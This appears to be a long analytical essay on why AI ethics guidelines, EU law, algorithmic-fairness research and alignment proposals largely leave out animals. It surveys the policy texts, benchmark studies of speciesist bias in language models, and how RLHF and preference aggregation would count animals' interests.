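The High-Level Expert Group's 2018 draft of the EU guidelines mentioned animals in its principle on avoiding harm but made no recommendation about them. The principle began with the rule that AI systems should not harm human beings. After two paragraphs on harm to people, the draft said that avoiding harm "may also be viewed in terms of harm to the environment and animals", and concluded in the same sentence that environmentally friendly AI might fall under the principle. A footnote told developers to consider computing power, data storage and the mining of minerals for batteries, none of which is about animals as individuals.

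The European Commission received more than 500 comments on the draft. When the group shortened the passage for the final version of April 2019, it replaced "animals" with the vaguer "all living beings", which also covers plants. But it also wrote that preventing harm "entails" considering them, which is firmer than the draft's "may be viewed". The change in wording could have come from the comments or from the shortening.

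In the final version, the expert group also wrote that "other sentient beings" should count as stakeholders throughout an AI system's life cycle, along with society and the environment. Accounts of the change tend to leave this passage out, though PANELFIT's *Societal and environmental well-being*, a page of guidance from an EU-funded project on data ethics, quotes it. The commitment is stronger than anything about animals in the draft, since a stakeholder has interests of its own, so the final guidelines weren't simply a retreat. In the glossary, the group gave humans a "unique and inalienable moral status" but added that a human-centric approach also includes other living beings that are part of the human ecosystem.

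Organisations tested the guidelines' checklist, which included a question about animals, until December 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the group presented a revised checklist for self-assessment in July 2020, so the 2019 question comes from a version that has since been replaced. The group also never explained how developers should treat animals as stakeholders when animals can't take part in consultations or surveys.

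In 2024 EU lawmakers cited the expert group's guidelines in the introductory part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They summarised the principle on social and environmental wellbeing as a duty to develop AI sustainably and "to benefit all human beings". The expert group's passage had contained that phrase and had also mentioned sentient beings, but the lawmakers left that mention out. This looks like the same process that removed the mention of sentient creatures when AI4People merged its six lists.

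### What the other texts contain

| Text | Legal force | Wording on animals |
|---|---|---|
| Montréal Declaration, 2018 | Voluntary | Wellbeing of "all sentient beings" |
| EU expert group's final guidelines, 2019 | Voluntary | "All living beings"; "other sentient beings" as stakeholders; a checklist question |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | Not binding, but member states report on it | "Animal welfare" in the preamble |
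| Serbia's ethical guidelines, 2023 | Guidance | AI must be in harmony with the wellbeing of humans, animals and the environment |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding, with fines | Nothing of substance |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the Act | "Non-human welfare" among example risks |

The Montréal Declaration also calls for AI to let people pursue their preferences only so long as they don't harm other sentient beings. Taken literally, this would rule out most uses of AI in factory farming, though the declaration is voluntary and nobody enforces it.

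UNESCO's Recommendation matters because human rights are part of UNESCO's mandate and come first among the Recommendation's values. Its preamble still recognises that AI can affect animal welfare, but the Recommendation doesn't turn this into a principle or a policy. A member state can therefore report on everything the Recommendation calls for without mentioning animals.

Serbia's guidelines name animals alongside people, both in their definition of ethics and in the requirement above. As of mid-2025, they appeared to be the only national AI policy that mentioned animals.

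The AI Act has no comparable wording. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If an AI system cut the ventilation in a shed and killed 20,000 hens, the loss could qualify as serious harm to the farmer's property, but the provider would have to report it only if the system counted as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing and credit, but not livestock farming.

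The Code of Practice covers animals more than the Act does, but less than some accounts suggest. It applies to the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and every signatory to its safety chapter has to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-human welfare is instead listed in an appendix, among examples for companies to consider when they look for other systemic risks. A company can meet the Code's requirements on this point by considering non-human welfare and finding no systemic risk.

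Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act provides for such codes, and signatories can use this one to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Code therefore has to be consistent with the Act, and this may limit what it can do for animals. The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market or on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A company that wanted to treat the suffering of farmed fish as a systemic risk would have to fit it under one of those headings, most likely "society as a whole".

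The only binding text of the six is also the only one with nothing substantial on animals. One law can't establish a pattern, but this one fits the idea that cost matters as well as vocabulary. A legal duty might cost a farming or software company a lot, while a kind phrase in a voluntary declaration costs it nothing.

### Does a human rights approach require the omission?

The philosopher Fiorella Battaglia comes close to saying that AI ethics inherited its human focus from human rights. In *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026), she argues that the European approach to AI ethics can't give animals equal moral consideration, because it relies on human rights and has no theory of value beyond them. Its mentions of animals and nature are then just items on a list. For example, the 2019 guidelines refer to "all living beings" without explaining why living beings matter or what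 to do when their interests conflict with human ones.

Battaglia also offers a historical reason, which is that AI ethics and environmental ethics developed mostly in isolation. Environmental philosophers came to see human-centredness as a cause of the ecological crisis, while AI ethicists embraced it as a protection against technology. The two fields began to connect only recently, largely because of the energy AI consumes. This would help explain why AI ethics took up sustainability but not concern for individual animals. Bossert and Hagendorff, in *The ethics of sustainable AI* (2023), similarly complain that work on sustainable AI mostly values animals and ecosystems for what they provide to people now or in future.

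But Battaglia accepts that human rights "can exclude or include" animals, and this concession seems more accurate than her main argument. The claim that every human has dignity doesn't imply that only humans have it. Most AI principles also don't depend on human rights for their meaning. "Do no harm", for example, could apply to a cow without any change to a theory of rights. Bossert and Hagendorff think that common principles such as fairness, avoiding harm, wellbeing and sustainability could cover animals, with transparency, accountability and privacy as the exceptions.

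European institutions have long worked on both human rights and animal welfare. The Council of Europe, home of the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted five conventions on animals between 1968 and 1987, covering transport, farming, slaughter, experiments and pets. A human rights organisation can evidently address animal suffering when the subject calls for it.

The EU treaties are an even closer test, because the expert group took the rights it used from them. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union describes animals as "sentient beings". It requires the EU and its member states to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" in policy areas including agriculture, transport, the internal market, and research and technological development. Lawmakers adopted the AI Act mainly under their powers over the internal market, so Article 13 appears to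 apply to it. The treaties that gave the expert group and the lawmakers their human rights language also gave them a legal basis for including animals.

Article 13 is weaker than it sounds, however. It gives animals no rights, and lawmakers can consider their welfare and still decide against them. It also allows for national customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. An EU official could reasonably reply that other laws already protect farm and laboratory animals and that a law on AI needn't repeat them, but those laws don't deal with software that decides when to treat or kill an animal. Parker and Coghlan's *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals* describes the law in areas such as automated farming and vehicles as absent or limited.

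Human rights made it easy to leave animals out, because writers who started from them could produce a complete and respectable set of principles without considering animals. But nothing in human rights required leaving animals out, and writers could have included them by adding a sentence, as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence does.

### Proposals to represent animals

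Parker and Coghlan are developing a broader framework for considering animals in AI policy. They want lawmakers to recognise that animals have a legitimate interest in how people develop and use AI, to build animal-centred risk assessment into AI governance, and to make sure developers and users take responsibility for animals. They also want institutions that permanently represent animals in decisions about AI. Their framework would cover farming, vehicles, chatbots and digital assistants, and systems designed for animals, including those used in conservation and veterinary care.

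In 2025 other advocates proposed that the EU's AI Act require companies to assess risks to sentient nonhumans and treat significant harm to them as a serious incident. They also asked for experts in animal welfare and animal law on the Act's two advisory bodies, the AI Board and the advisory forum. The forum is the more realistic target because it exists to bring in outside interests such as industry, academics and civil society, whereas the Board consists of representatives of the member states. The advocates also wanted a seat for animals on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which had already delivered its final report in 2024.

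Changing the definition of a serious incident would probably do more than any of the seats, at least for systems that the Act treats as high-risk. Somebody would have to write a report when hens die, and regulators could count the reports. Nobody now knows how often AI systems harm animals, partly because no law requires anyone to record it.

Permanent representation has a precedent in EU law, which requires laboratories that use animals to have an animal-welfare body that advises staff on the animals' care. That body works within an institution that has already decided to use animals, and representatives in AI governance would have the same problem. A vet and a campaigner against factory farming might disagree about an AI system that detects sick chickens early. Both could claim to speak for the chickens, so a law creating a seat for animals' representatives would have to specify who can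 fill it.

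## Why does research on bias in AI leave out species?

Algorithmic fairness is research on measuring and reducing unjustified differences in how AI systems treat groups. In early 2022, *Speciesist bias in AI* reported that the field had completely disregarded bias against animals and had no technical or organisational means of reducing it. Yet this seems like the part of AI ethics most likely to take up animals, since critics of speciesism modelled the word on "racism" and "sexism", and fairness researchers already look for both in software.

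Part of the explanation is practical. Researchers tend to study groups the law protects, groups that have suffered in well-known scandals, and groups whose members can complain. But they have also studied bias against groups of people outside these categories, so practical reasons can't fully explain why species is left out. A difference in treatment looks like bias only to someone who already thinks it unjust, and most people see nothing unjust in eating pigs but not dogs.

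### How fairness researchers choose their groups

A fairness test needs a decision and a label that sorts the affected people into groups. For a hiring program, one of the simplest tests asks whether the program recommends the same share of applicants from each group:

P(recommended | group A) = P(recommended | group B)

Other tests compare error rates, such as how often the program rejects qualified applicants from each group. All of these formulas can be applied to any groups, even applicants with large and small feet, so researchers need other grounds for choosing which groups to compare.

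Many of the groups studied in bias research come from anti-discrimination law. US employment law, for example, forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and later statutes added age and disability. Even a rule that looks neutral can break this law if it disadvantages one of these groups without a good business reason. Companies therefore have a practical reason to test for such effects, but much less reason to test for bias against animals, which can't sue them for discrimination.

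Research on bias already goes beyond the law, though. According to *Speciesist bias in AI*, the attributes that researchers typically protect also include political orientation, social class and appearance. US federal law gives job applicants at private companies little or no protection on those grounds. Researchers added them because they thought people suffer unfairly on account of them, and could have added species for the same reason.

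Other groups entered bias research through well-known cases. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, the program had rated Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst system misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Each case gave later researchers a group, a harm and something to measure. No scandal about an animal seems to have had a similar effect on the field. *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* calls the work on algorithmic injustice vital and sometimes courageous, but notes that it has largely ignored animals.

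The standard tests for bias are also hard to apply to animals. Animals don't apply for jobs or loans, so there are few decisions in which their treatment can be compared with people's. It is easier to compare one kind of animal with another, for example by checking whether a chatbot discusses pigs differently from dogs. Most of the examples in *Speciesist bias in AI* are comparisons of this kind.

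When an AI system is biased against animals, the harm to them is usually indirect. Fairness researchers distinguish harms of allocation, such as losing a job, from harms of representation, such as a demeaning stereotype. A chatbot that associates pigs with bacon causes the second kind, if any. Pigs can't read its answers, so the answers can hurt them only by influencing what people buy, build or vote for.

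### Animals can't report a harm

Singer and Tse (2022) also argue that developers can learn about problems from the people affected, and that good developers consult those people during design. Animals can't report a harm, and they may not understand a well-meaning developer who wants their opinion. They also can't switch a machine off, and a hen in an automated shed doesn't know that there is a switch. Singer and Tse regard this inability as a loss of information as well as of safety, because an AI system can learn what people want from when they switch it off.

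Singer and Tse give the example of a household robot that bumps into a baby. The collision hurts but leaves no mark, and the parents are out of the room. The lack of a report plainly wouldn't make this acceptable, and the same goes for a collision with the family dog. They conclude that the only reliable way to get a record is to design the robot to recognise that it has hurt someone, store the evidence and report it. Because developers may prefer not to know, Singer and Tse want the reports to reach regulators and animal protection organisations too. For factory farms, they also want officials to make unannounced inspections.

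AI might eventually reduce the problem. Singer and Tse suggest that systems could learn to infer an animal's feelings from its sounds, movements, heart rate and hormones. They want independent experts to assess the results, because a farm owner's commercial interests conflict with the animals' interests.

The argument has a limit, because being unable to complain seems to matter most when nobody else has a reason to complain on the animal's behalf. The baby in their example can't complain either, but parents and courts act for babies. Dogs have owners who would be angry with the manufacturer, which may be why developers already train household robots to avoid pets. A factory-farmed hen also has an owner, but the owner makes money from the conditions that harm the hen.

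Tse and Singer also raise a legal problem in *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (Nautilus, 2025). The UK's Animal Welfare Act makes it an offence for "a person" to neglect the needs of an animal they are responsible for. If AI and robots run every part of a farm, it may be unclear who that person is. Farm workers also occasionally tell welfare organisations about things they found too hard to bear, and a fully automated farm would have no workers to do this.

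But complaints played only a small part in the famous fairness cases. A defendant can't tell from a single risk score that a program makes more mistakes about Black people. ProPublica found the pattern by comparing thousands of scores with what the defendants later did, and Buolamwini and Gebru put together their own set of photographs. Outsiders could investigate harm to animals in the same way if they had the data. They usually can't get data from inside a chicken shed, so Singer and Tse's argument is convincing for physical harm on farms. It explains much less about chatbots and image collections, which anyone can test directly.

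### The first study of speciesist bias

Hagendorff, Bossert, Tse and Singer carried out such tests for *Speciesist bias in AI* in 2022. They presented it as the first paper to describe speciesist bias in AI systems, though Masashi Takeshita and two colleagues published a separate study of language models the same year. The systems in both studies are now obsolete, so the results show what AI systems had learned by about 2021.

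Hagendorff, who ran the tests, started with large collections of labelled photographs that developers use to train image recognition systems. These collections mostly showed cows, pigs and chickens in fields, while most real ones live in crowded sheds. In ImageNet, the best known collection, the category "food fish" contained many pictures of anglers with their catch. Some kinds of lobster and crab appeared almost only in kitchens and restaurants.

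He then collected 100 photographs each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs, and used them to test five models trained on ImageNet. All five did worse on the factory-farmed animals. The gap in accuracy ranged from 21% to 46% for four of the models and was smallest for the fifth, Vision Transformer.

The next tests used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

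cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score for two word vectors is close to 1 when people use the words in similar ways and close to 0 when the words are unrelated. Using vectors from Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter, Hagendorff measured how close 20 positive adjectives, such as "friendly" and "intelligent", were to six words for humans, six for farmed animals and six for non-farmed animals. In all three sets of vectors, the words for humans were closest to the positive adjectives, followed by those for non-farmed animals and then farmed animals. Some of this gap may come from the words' other uses, since "chicken" is also an ingredient and "pig" an insult.

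The large language model GPT-3 answered the question "What are pigs good for?" with "pork, bacon, ham, sausages", while its answer for dogs was "companionship, hunting, herding, protection". A sample answer in the prompt listed meat among the uses of sheep, which may have influenced the model's answers.

A better test gave GPT-3 nine sentences, such as one about a dog and a pig playing in a meadow, with questions about which animal should be confined, which is slaughtered and which looks ugly. The sentences contained no information relevant to the questions. GPT-3 chose only the farmed animal seven times for confinement and seven times for slaughter. It called the farmed animal ugly four times and answered "unknown" the other five. The answers about slaughter could just be good guesses about which animals are slaughtered, but whether an animal *should* be confined is a moral question.

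Hagendorff also tested Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgements. Delphi rated killing a dog as wrong, even in a culture that accepts it, but rated killing a pig as okay, even after the pig had led a miserable life in a factory farm. It also rated killing animals as wrong and killing farmed animals as okay, a contradiction that many people would probably accept.

The study couldn't test recommendation systems because companies keep them secret. It suggested that someone who searches for "animal charities" will mostly find organisations for dogs and cats, and that charities for farmed animals receive fewer donations as a result. This is plausible, but the study has no data on it.

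### Does species belong in fairness research?

A few months later, a researcher in machine learning and computer vision published a short critique in the same journal. He mainly objected that the study treated any difference between species as unjust without looking for innocent explanations. Factory-farmed hens may be harder to recognise because sheds have complicated lighting and crowded backgrounds. People may call a poodle cuter than a tarantula without thinking that the tarantula's suffering matters less.

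In their reply, Hagendorff and his co-authors pointed out that they had explicitly accepted differences in treatment that reflect differences in animals' capacities and interests. They also argued that an innocent cause doesn't make a bias harmless. Face recognition works less well on Black people partly because of how cameras capture light, but researchers still regard this as a problem to fix. On cuteness, they argued that giving favourable descriptions mostly to one group can help keep another group's status low, whatever any single speaker intends.

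They are right that a bias can matter whatever its cause. The comparison with face recognition is weaker, because a person whom a system fails to recognise may be locked out of an account or arrested, while a hen loses nothing obvious when a general-purpose image model fails to recognise her. The image test also compared hens with hens and pigs with pigs in different surroundings, so it measured bias about farms more than bias about species. The suggested harm is that consumers get a false picture of farming and go on buying its products. That could well happen, but neither the study nor the reply measured it.

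The two sides also disagreed about the standard for judging AI systems. *Speciesist bias in AI* generally favors a model of the world as it should be over a model of the world as it is, so it counts even an accurate reflection of people's prejudices as a bias. For photographs of farms, however, it calls for accuracy, because pleasant pictures help to hide bad conditions. These positions are consistent if the aim is to reduce harm to animals, but a fairness researcher who doesn't share that aim has no independent standard for finding fault in either case.

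Fairness research on people has the same difficulty in principle. A program that associates nurses with women is accurate about most nurses, and researchers call this a bias because they think the stereotype holds people back, a view they seldom have to defend. Hagendorff and his co-authors acknowledged that speciesist bias is different, since most of society shares and accepts the attitudes that AI systems reproduce. That acceptance probably explains more of the omission than the law does, because a researcher who eats pork is unlikely to see a problem in GPT-3's answer about pigs.

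### Tests of language models in 2024 and 2025

Animals cannot complain about biased answers, so Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, tried having a language model judge answers from the animal's point of view. They wrote 24 question templates, filled in each with 17 different animals, and had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answer from eight perspectives, such as utilitarianism and public opinion, which produced 3,264 answers per model. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on truthfulness about how people treat the animal and, separately, on consideration of the animal's perspective.

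When asked whether it is okay to experiment on dogs, for example, GPT-4 replied that the issue is complex and that opinions vary widely. The answer got 85 for truthfulness but only 50 for consideration, because it didn't mention the dog's pain, fear or stress. The average scores for consideration varied with the animal and with the perspective that the model had adopted:

| Perspective | Dog | Chicken | Cow | Pig | Shrimp |
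|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 96 | 80 | 91 | 82 | 91 |
| Public opinion | 92 | 57 | 54 | 45 | 23 |
| Anthropocentric instrumentalism (animals matter as means to human ends) | 51 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The gap between dogs and farmed animals was fairly small when the models gave utilitarian answers and large when they imitated public opinion. The models therefore seem to have learned the usual ranking of animals as one view among several. But GPT-4 graded its own answers as well as Claude's, and nobody knows how well GPT-4 represents the perspective of a shrimp. Ghose and colleagues called the system a proof of concept and didn't claim to have validated it.

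They also reported that researchers at Google DeepMind maintained a list of more than 200 methods for evaluating the social effects of AI, and that none of the methods covered animals.

Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues brought the subject to the FAccT conference in 2025. Their test, AnimalHarmBench, checked for text that could contribute to harming animals. It used questions from Reddit and 2,500 artificial ones, made by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 general scenarios. The shared scenarios made it easy to compare animals, but each had to make sense for every animal. This ruled out questions about milk and eggs, although dairy and egg farming affect billions of animals.

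The largest study of speciesism is *Speciesism in AI*, from August 2025. Its benchmark, SpeciesismBench, contains 1,003 statements that a language model wrote and three people checked. They are ordinary remarks, such as praise for a pigskin jacket or for the taste of goose liver. The study tested whether 17 models would class each statement as speciesist and as morally wrong. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. The share classed as wrong was 49% for statements about fur, 38% for hunting, 30% for leather and 28% for meat. This order roughly matches how controversial each practice is in Western countries.

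Newer models weren't reliably more critical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 30% of the statements as wrong, while versions 3.7 and 4 classified 19% and 21% as wrong. Scores for Google's Gemini models fell with each version.

The 34% is hard to interpret, because a model gets a perfect score on the benchmark by condemning every statement. Someone who thinks leather is acceptable would regard a low score as good judgement. The study also didn't ask people about the statements, so it doesn't show whether the models were more or less critical than the public.

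Its second part did compare models with people, using questionnaires and dilemmas from psychology, and the results point in different directions:

- **Stated attitudes.** On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesist attitudes, American adults had averaged about 3.6. The seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3.
- **Sinking boats.** The models nearly always saved one human rather than many dogs or pigs, even when there were 100 animals. They favoured humans more strongly than adults did, and far more strongly than children aged five to nine.
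- **A human or a chimpanzee.** People chose to give life-saving medicine to the human whatever the two patients' mental abilities. When the study described those abilities as equal, all seven models were indifferent. When the chimpanzee was the more capable, five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee.

One tentative explanation in the study is that models give more weight to mental ability than to species, and treat humans as having more of it unless told otherwise. The questionnaires were probably in the models' training data, so the models may have identified them and predicted which answers would look good.

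The third part is the most useful for studying bias because it varied the animal and kept the request the same. Four models had to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. They refused or objected 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but went along with the prompt 59% of the time when it was a pig, cow or chicken. They offered justifications for violence in 19% of the answers about farmed animals and in under 1% of those about the other animals. The one big exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which objected to 71% of the prompts about farmed animals, so a model can learn from human writing without adopting its usual attitude to these animals.

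### Results from 2026

Newer models mention animal welfare more often. In October 2023, Tse and Singer asked several chatbots about the ethics of poisoning a neighbour's farm. When the animals were chickens, pigs or fish, GPT-4 usually discussed only the harm to the neighbour. When they asked about a fish farm again in November 2025, ChatGPT listed the suffering and death of the fish. Asked for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues, GPT-5.1 included animal welfare in six of its ten answers, though never in the top three. But the chatbots still provided recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs. These results come from a magazine article in Nautilus, not a controlled study.

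A more systematic test, *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also found the familiar ranking of animals. It put 1,088 conversations to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each conversation begins with an everyday question that doesn't mention welfare. In one, a dairy farmer says that a consultant recommends separating calves from their mothers at birth to save labour. The next message asks about welfare directly, and three more push the model to change its answer, for example by appealing to cost or tradition. The models gave the most robust support to companion animals, followed by wild animals, and the least to farmed animals and invertebrates.

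The ability to notice a welfare problem was partly separate from the ability to hold a position on it. Four of the seven models changed rank between the two measures, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell from fifth to last. Comparisons between companies need some caution because a Claude model wrote the opening questions, which probably raised Claude's scores for noticing problems. The ranking of animals appeared across models, so this flaw is less likely to explain it.

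Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) tests models' actions rather than their answers. In its TAC test, models act as travel agents and book activities, and the score is the share of bookings that avoid harming animals. GPT-5.2 did best of the six models tested, with about 45%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 32%. Most models avoided bullfights but readily booked animal races and shows with captive animals. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 came first overall in Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, which rewards models for explaining why a request would cause harm and suggesting an alternative.

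According to the *TAC Evaluation Report* (2026), an instruction to consider animal welfare raised the Claude models' scores by 47 to 49 percentage points, to around 80%. GPT-5.2 gained 25 points, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less. The Claude models could evidently identify activities that harm animals but didn't use that information unless asked to. Many human travel agents probably also consider animal welfare only when asked.

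It is still unclear how well scores like these predict harm. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark (ANIMA)* (2026) raises the question of whether a higher score on the successor to AnimalHarmBench corresponds to a lower risk for animals. The same question applies to every test here that scores only text, because none of them tracks what happens to animals.

### How far the subject has got

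Fairness researchers can no longer cite a lack of methods as a reason for not testing for bias against animals. With the FAccT paper, the subject also meets the rough criterion for reaching insiders in AI ethics. But that paper was one of 206 at the 2025 conference.

The same few people also keep appearing in this research. Hagendorff worked on both the 2022 study and SpeciesismBench, Tse and Singer worked on the 2022 study and the 2024 evaluation system, and Kanepajs and Ghose worked on the 2026 conversation test. Studies by independent researchers without a prior interest in animals would make the results more convincing and would be better evidence that the field had taken up the subject.

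Comparing how models treat dogs and pigs may be the easiest way to start studying species bias. To call a model biased for valuing a human above a pig, a researcher has to take a position on one of the most disputed questions in ethics. Asking why a model refuses to discuss killing a dog but helps with killing a pig requires a smaller commitment, because the two animals have similar capacities to suffer. A defender of the difference could reply that people have special relationships with dogs. That would be a reason for people to care more about their own dogs, but it is harder to see why it should make a stranger's pig matter less than a stranger's dog.

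## Why does alignment take humans as its reference point?

Most alignment proposals would have an AI system learn its values from people or follow their intentions. A system that learned its values from people would probably learn to treat pigs differently from dogs, but the proposals usually give animals only a sentence or two. Some researchers left animals aside because they wanted to solve the problem of control before arguing about whose interests a system should serve, and others because they thought people's considered wishes would protect animals anyway.

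### What three definitions of alignment imply for animals

In one of the earliest and most ambitious proposals, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a very powerful AI to act on the wishes people would have if they were better informed, thought more quickly and came closer to their own ideals. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would work out what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and had better self-control. It would then act on those wishes to the extent that most of these improved people would want the same things.

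The extrapolation starts from humans only, so animals get only the protection that the improved humans would choose to give them. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Adrià Moret (2023) writes that Yudkowsky and others would likely defend this by arguing that if the interests of other sentient beings ought to count, the procedure will reveal it.

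In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a more practical design, in which a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain about what these are and learns about them from what people do. Moret also credits Russell with the argument that human preferences already include the wellbeing of animals. On this argument, a machine that plans further ahead than people do might look after animals well enough.

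Whether this works depends on how the machine interprets behaviour. Many people say they care how hens live and then buy the cheapest eggs. Russell's machine could infer either that shoppers don't know how the hens are kept or that they know and don't much mind, because their purchases fit both explanations.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, comes closest of the three to including animals. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with. Ziesche, in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021), worked out what five of them might involve for an animal:

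| Target | For a person, the system does | For an animal, this would require |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | (Ziesche sets this one aside) |
| Expressed intentions | What I intend | Ways for animals to report what they want |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | Observing what animals seek and avoid |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | Working out an animal's long-term interests, and sometimes overriding its choices |
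| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Measuring health, stress and pain |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | Possibly intervening to reduce suffering in the wild |

Gabriel begins with the questions that AI raises for "sentient life more widely". When he discusses interests, he asks whether animals' interests count or only humans'. He prefers to align AI with values, partly because values can cover animal welfare, which an approach based only on people's wishes or interests might overlook.

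Animals then drop out of Gabriel's discussion. He argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than the true moral theory, because people disagree about morality and nobody should impose their own view on everyone else. He considers a worldwide consensus on human rights, methods such as voting that combine people's views, and John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Behind Gabriel's version of the veil, people don't know how rich they are or what they believe, but they do know that they are human. They would presumably choose different rules if they might turn out to be animals.

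Ziesche points out that Gabriel mentions animals at first but not when he gets to the details. This seems to be because Gabriel was trying to prevent some people from dominating others through AI, and animals aren't part of that conflict.

### How training passes the choice on to models

*Positive AI* (2023) compares alignment to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the agent) has to pursue the goals of another (the principal), as a builder does for a homeowner. An AI system's principals are its designers and users. Animals can be bystanders in this arrangement but not principals.

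Companies train their models in ways that fit this description. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

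The company then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Animals don't rate answers, so their interests can affect the scores only if the raters think of animals or the company's instructions mention them.

Other methods rely more on written rules. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed, a model learns the company's safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm. The animal advocacy charity Animal Ethics says in *Why current language models should align* (2026) that "harm" usually means harm to people, institutions or property.

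Animal Ethics calls this exclusion a moral choice rather than a technical one, because a company could use the same methods to teach concern for animals by adding a principle or changing the instructions to raters. I think this is right about written rules. Ratings are harder to fix, because raters who share the usual attitudes to farmed animals will pass those attitudes on to the model even if the instructions are good. Users may also mark an answer down if they ask for a chicken recipe and get a paragraph about broiler farms, and many such ratings would teach the model not to bring the subject up. This is a guess about how training works in practice, since companies don't publish most of their rating data.

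*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an attempt to teach models compassion for animals through additional training documents. The researchers chose animals partly because ordinary training focuses on them so little. The effects of the new documents are easier to see when there is little existing training on the same subject for them to interact with.

### Who has standing?

Baum asked whose values an AI system should take into account, and borrowed the legal term "standing" to describe the question. In law, a person without standing can't bring a case, however strong it is. According to Ziesche, Baum discussed several groups whose standing is hard to decide, including psychopaths, children and animals.

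Voting can't settle who has standing, because someone has to decide who gets a vote before the vote takes place. Gabriel cites Baum on this point and accepts that it applies to methods for combining people's views in general.

The choice of reference point can reverse a decision. Suppose a village of 100 people asks an AI system whether to build a new barn. Each person would gain 1 unit of benefit from cheaper eggs, and each of 10,000 hens would lose 0.1 unit from crowding. The barn produces a gain of 100 units if the system counts only the people, but a net loss of 900 if it also counts the hens. These numbers are invented, and adding them up requires that benefits to people and losses to hens can be measured on one scale.

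If only people have standing, and each cares only about their own benefit, the plan wins by 100:

100 × 1 = 100

If the hens have standing too, it loses by 900:

100 × 1 − 10,000 × 0.1 = 100 − 1,000 = −900

Now suppose that the hens have no standing but five of the villagers care about them. Each of the five puts a weight w on the hens' total loss of 1,000, so the plan is worth 1 − 1,000w to each of them. The human total is then

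95 × 1 + 5 × (1 − 1,000w) = 100 − 5,000w

This turns negative when w is above 0.02. A system that adds up human preferences would reject the barn if the five cared enough. In a vote, the barn would still win 95 to 5, however much they cared.

RLHF would work more like the vote. If 95 of 100 raters prefer an answer that recommends the barn, the formula above fits their choices best when that answer scores ln(95/5), or about 2.9, higher than the alternative. That gap would be the same whether the five dissenters were mildly uneasy or horrified, because raters only say which answer is better. CEV's result would depend on whether the other 95 would change their minds after learning more about hens.

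Adding up human preferences gives an odd result even when the total favors the hens. With w at 0.2, the human total is −900, the same as if the hens had standing. But if ten villagers cared that much, the total would be −1,900, and if none did, it would be +100. The hens would suffer equally in all three cases. Counting animals only through human preferences measures how many people care about them and how strongly, which can differ greatly from how much the animals suffer.

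Gabriel makes a similar point about future people. He notes that aligning AI with the preferences of people alive today protects future generations only if people today care about them, and that they are likely to care less about generations in the distant future. He thinks it is better to start from the view that future people have value in themselves. He doesn't apply this reasoning to animals, but it seems to fit them just as well.

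### Extracting and combining animals' values

Giving hens standing wouldn't tell anyone what they want. Ziesche divides the remaining work into extraction, which means finding out what animals value, and aggregation, which means combining their values with each other's and with ours. (He leaves aside the technical problem of getting the result into a machine.)

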